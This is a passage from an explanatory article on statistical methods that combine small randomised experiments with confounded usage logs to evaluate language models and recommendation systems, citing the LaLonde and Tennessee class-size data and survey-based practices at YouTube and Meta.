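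This can extend a small experiment to cases it did not include. For example, the log might understate the large model's advantage by 5 points on easy requests, 10 on medium ones and 15 on hard ones, because people save that model for difficult work. A straight line through these errors would add 20 points for very hard requests, which the experiment left out. If the log's true error there is 30 points, the corrected estimate will still be 10 points too low, and the experiment has no data that would show this. Assuming a linear error is still weaker than assuming no hidden confounding, which would mean that η is zero everywhere.

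Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 4,218 pupils from a Tennessee experiment that had randomly assigned children to small or regular classes. They kept a random sample of 10% to 50% of the rural and inner-city pupils as their small experiment. They made a misleading "log" from the remaining pupils, including all those from urban and suburban schools, by removing the better-scoring half of the children in small classes. They also hid the type of school. Their method predicted the effect of a small class more accurately than models trained on either source alone. The method can therefore correct a severe bias, but the researchers created that bias with one simple rule. Confounding among an assistant's users may not fit a straight line as well.

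### Letting the experiment decide how much to trust the log

The same idea can work without any assumption about the form of the bias. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*, take a weighted average in the simplest case:

estimate = (1 − λ) × experimental average + λ × log average

To choose λ, they split the experiment into parts, for example five. For each possible λ, they combine four parts with the log, measure how far the result is from the fifth part, and repeat this with each part left out in turn. They keep the λ with the smallest average squared gap. This λ is near zero when the log is badly biased, because the log pulls the combined estimate away from the part left out, and higher when the log is accurate, because the log then makes the combined estimate steadier.

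They applied this to LaLonde's job-training data, using Dehejia and Wahba's sample of 185 trainees and 260 controls as the experiment and the men from the survey data as the log.

| Estimated effect on 1978 earnings | No adjustment | Adjusted for 1975 earnings | Adjusted for all recorded facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment alone | $1,794 | $1,750 | $1,671 |
| PSID men as controls | −$15,205 | −$582 | $4 |
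| Experiment combined with PSID | $1,761 | $1,511 | $1,282 |
| CPS men as controls | −$8,498 | −$78 | $1,066 |
| Experiment combined with CPS | $1,740 | $1,465 | $1,162 |

The method avoided the worst errors. Without adjustment, λ was about zero for the PSID men. With more adjustment, it rose to 0.8 for the PSID men and almost 1 for the CPS men. The adjusted figures overstate the surveys' influence, because in those versions λ weights two penalties instead of two averages. With adjustment for 1975 earnings, for instance, λ for the CPS men was 0.9, but the combined estimate moved only about a sixth of the way from the experiment's figure to the survey's.

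To test whether adding survey data improved on the experiment alone, Yang and colleagues generated artificial data that resembled the real samples but had a known true effect. The experiment alone had a typical error of about $647. Adding survey data raised the error in five of the six cases, to as much as $768, and lowered it in one, the fully adjusted CPS men, to $617.

The likely reason is that the analyst has to use the same small experiment to estimate both the quantity of interest and the log's bias, b. If b were known and the log were so large that chance error was negligible, the best weight to give the log would be s²/(s² + b²), where s is the experiment's standard error, and combining the two sources would always help. But a small experiment gives an imprecise estimate of b, so the analyst will sometimes trust a badly biased log. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the method reduced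 the mean squared error by 10% to 35% when the bias was about 0.8 times the experiment's standard error. It made little difference when the bias was 1.2 times the standard error, and multiplied the mean squared error by 1.2 to 1.8 when the bias was twice the standard error.

A larger experiment has a smaller standard error, so a log has to be more accurate to be worth adding. If an assistant's log had a bias of 0.161 standard deviations, the typical spread that Bernard and colleagues found, it would stop helping once the experiment had about 225 users, half in each group. A company with millions of users can easily run a larger experiment, so it has little use for the log when simply choosing between two versions. Logs are more useful when the experiment has little data for each comparison, for instance when a company wants to know which of 20 models suits each kind of request.

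### Testing the combinations on language models

Jin and Syrgkanis study that harder question in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*. They are concerned that people choose models that suit them. For example, 80% of readers might like short summaries and 20% long ones, with each reader giving 0.9 to the kind they like and 0.5 to the other. If everyone picks the model that suits them, both models average 0.9 in the log. With random assignment, the short-summary model would average 0.82 and the long-summary model 0.58. Recording the text of each summary doesn't solve the problem, because only people who had chosen that style rated it.

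Jin and Syrgkanis show that a company can recover the true averages by combining a small experiment with reruns of every model on stored prompts. The experiment assigns models at random and collects scores, from which the company learns what users in general think of a given response to a given prompt. The reruns show what each model would have written. The company then predicts the score of each new response and averages the predictions for each model. This comparison is valid without the log, which can only make the predictions more precise.

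This result holds only if the stored context includes everything that influences the response, the scores mean the same thing in the experiment as in the log, and the experiment covers the kinds of response that the models produce. It also applies only to single responses. In a longer conversation, a user's later messages reflect what they want and how they judged earlier answers, and those messages influence what the model writes next.

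To find out when a log helps, the researchers stored 20 systems' summaries of 48 difficult news articles. A language model scored each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four imaginary types of user weighed these qualities differently. The researchers built logs in which a user's type influenced which system they got, and experiments that assigned systems at random. Each method then recommended a system for about ten new articles. A method's regret is the best system's score for an article minus the recommended system's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

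The table describes the six methods. The middle columns give regret with 20,000 logged scores. The last column gives the average percentage by which each method's regret exceeded the best method's, over 48 combinations of sample size, confounding and scoring rule.

| Method | Use of the log | 20 randomised scores | 200 randomised scores | Excess regret (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | None | 0.0140 | 0.0118 | 8.8 |
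| Log only | Predicts scores from logged scores | 0.0123 | 0.0123 | 7.9 |
| Log features | Supplies a few features, and the experiment supplies the scores | 0.0365 | 0.0124 | 77.6 |
| Grounding | Predicts scores, and the experiment corrects them | 0.0133 | 0.0135 | 7.9 |
| Pooling | Joins the experiment in one model, with a cross-validated weight | 0.0120 | 0.0120 | 4.8 |
| Pooled residuals | Predicts scores, and pooled data correct them | – | – | 24.0 |

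Logs helped when randomised scores were very scarce. With only 20, pooling them with the log lowered regret from 0.0140 to 0.0120, and a smaller log of 2,000 scores lowered it from 0.0170 to 0.0128. With 200 randomised scores, using them alone did slightly better than any method that used the log.

These differences are small and noisy. The experiment-only method does not use the log, so its regret should not depend on the log's size, yet with 20 randomised scores it was 0.0170 in one set of runs and 0.0140 in the other. That gap, presumably due to chance, is about as large as the benefit of the log. The log alone did nearly as well as pooling, which suggests that the simulated confounding seldom changed which system looked best.

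Another scoring rule made the logs less useful. Under it, each type of user cared almost only about their favourite quality, and a summary scored very low unless it was nearly perfect. Average regret rose to 0.0376 for the experiment alone, 0.0423 for pooling and about 0.0477 for the log alone. When tastes differ this sharply, data from the people who choose a system probably tell us less about everyone else.

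The pattern was similar in a simulation with known true scores. With 20,000 logged scores and 20 randomised ones, pooling the two performed best at all six levels of confounding, but with 100 randomised scores, using only the randomised scores performed best at five of the six.

Choosing well for each article turned out to be a different problem from estimating each system's average score. To estimate the averages, Jin and Syrgkanis tried a doubly robust correction, which works much like prediction-powered inference. With 800 randomised scores, it reduced the log-only method's typical error from 0.048 to 0.031. With 100 scores, or about five per system, it raised the pooled method's error from 0.048 to 0.072 because the correction was so noisy.

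The second benchmark used software problems with real candidate fixes. Each fix earned points for solving the problem and for qualities such as its size and how closely it kept to the issue. When only those other qualities counted, the log-features method beat the best log-based method by 0.0039. When solving the problem had full weight, it lost by 0.0415, because its features described what a fix looked like and hardly predicted whether it worked. The methods that learned directly from logged outcomes did better there, but those outcomes included software test results, which a log of copied code would not contain.

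Jin and Syrgkanis built their logs and experiments by resampling stored outputs, and they advise confirming any choice of model in a live randomised trial. Even so, their results fit those from LaLonde's data, where a log helped only when the experiment was too small to settle the question, and not always then.

### What companies do in practice

Companies already use simpler combinations, and each deals with a different error.

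| Design | Example | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask randomly chosen users to compare two answers | OpenAI, which uses side-by-side choices in tests of ChatGPT | Differences between prompts, and most of the bias from who volunteers a reaction | Users who skip the question, hasty choices, hidden faults |
| Randomise a small share of traffic | Netflix, for rows on its homepage | Confounding | The gap between behaviour and satisfaction |
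| Survey users and predict the answers from behaviour | YouTube and Meta, for videos | Much of the gap between behaviour and stated satisfaction | Users who don't answer, hidden faults, harm to outsiders |
| Take prompts from logs and labels from people | OpenAI, for InstructGPT | Prompts unlike those of real users, and bias from who reacts | Annotators' wrong guesses about what the user wanted |
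| Use logs to choose what to label | Peng and colleagues, who searched for complaints about justified refusals | Too few labels for rare problems | Problems that leave no trace in the log |

When traffic is high, randomising a small share of it is enough to detect small differences between versions. If an assistant answers ten million requests from different users in a day and 1% of them are randomly assigned to one of two versions, the experiment has 100,000 cases. The standard error of the difference between the versions is then about 0.006 standard deviations. If the true difference is 0.02 standard deviations, the chance of picking the worse version is less than 0.1%. It would be 43% for a comparison based on logs whose error has a standard deviation of 0.12 on the same scale. But the experiment still measures users' behaviour rather than their satisfaction.

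Surveys address that problem. YouTube says it moved from clicks to watch time in 2012 after finding that people clicked on videos that turned out not to be what they wanted. It then began using surveys, because people also regret some of what they watch. It asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". A model trained on the answers predicts how other viewers would respond, and YouTube checks its predictions against answers held out of training. YouTube's help page lists survey responses alongside likes, shares and viewing history as signals for recommendations.

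Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports results for a similar system. Facebook asks users in randomly selected viewing sessions how well a video matches their interests. Meta then trains a small model to predict the answers, using its main system's predictions of behaviour as inputs. The new model was 71.5% accurate, compared with 59.5% for Meta's previous rule for guessing interests from behaviour. Users confirmed 48.3% of the matches identified by the old rule and 63.2% of those identified by the new model.

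Together with the share of true matches that each method found, these figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos were a match. Answering "no match" every time would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The figures also imply that the old rule's predictions correlated with users' answers at about 0.14, and the new model's at about 0.41. In prediction-powered inference, the old rule would reduce the number of labels needed by about 2%, and the new model by about 17%. A few thousand answers a day thus made the same behavioural data much more informative.

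In an A/B test with more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and engagement rose by 5.2%. Some improvement in ratings is expected because the system was trained to increase high ratings, but Meta also reports better retention. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) likewise describes a survey-based model that increased engagement and retention in A/B tests when used in the final ranking stage of a social media platform.

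A low response rate can bias even a random survey. Meta weights the answers to correct for people who do not reply, and *USM* (2024) trains a separate model to predict who will submit a survey. Like the corrections for thumbs ratings, these fail if satisfied and dissatisfied people with the same recorded facts reply at different rates. YouTube's check on held-back answers cannot detect this bias, because those answers also come from people who chose to reply.

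YouTube also acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For such topics it relies on evaluators who follow published guidelines, and on experts such as doctors for medical claims. It then trains a model to apply their judgments to all videos. These judgments are in effect preference labels from people other than the viewers, and YouTube lets them override both viewing behaviour and viewers' own ratings.

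An assistant's developer can divide the work in the same way, taking prompts from logs and having trained annotators judge the responses, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Showing annotators the user's next message as well would reduce their guesswork.

Logs can also help decide which conversations to label. Suppose users complain in 5% of conversations, and 40% of those conversations contain a serious fault, compared with 2% of the rest. A thousand labels spread at random would find about 39 faults. If half of the labels went to conversations with complaints, they would find about 210. About 21% of the labelled conversations would then contain a fault, compared with 3.9% of all conversations, so the company would have to weight the two groups by their true sizes to estimate the overall rate. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most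 work on prediction-powered evaluation of AI assumes that the rule for choosing cases does not depend on earlier labels, but recent extensions allow the choice to adapt as results come in.

A company still has to label some conversations in which nobody complained. In this example, those conversations account for 1.9 percentage points of the 3.9% serious-fault rate, so a company that labelled only conversations with complaints would miss nearly half of the serious faults and would see no sign of them in its log.
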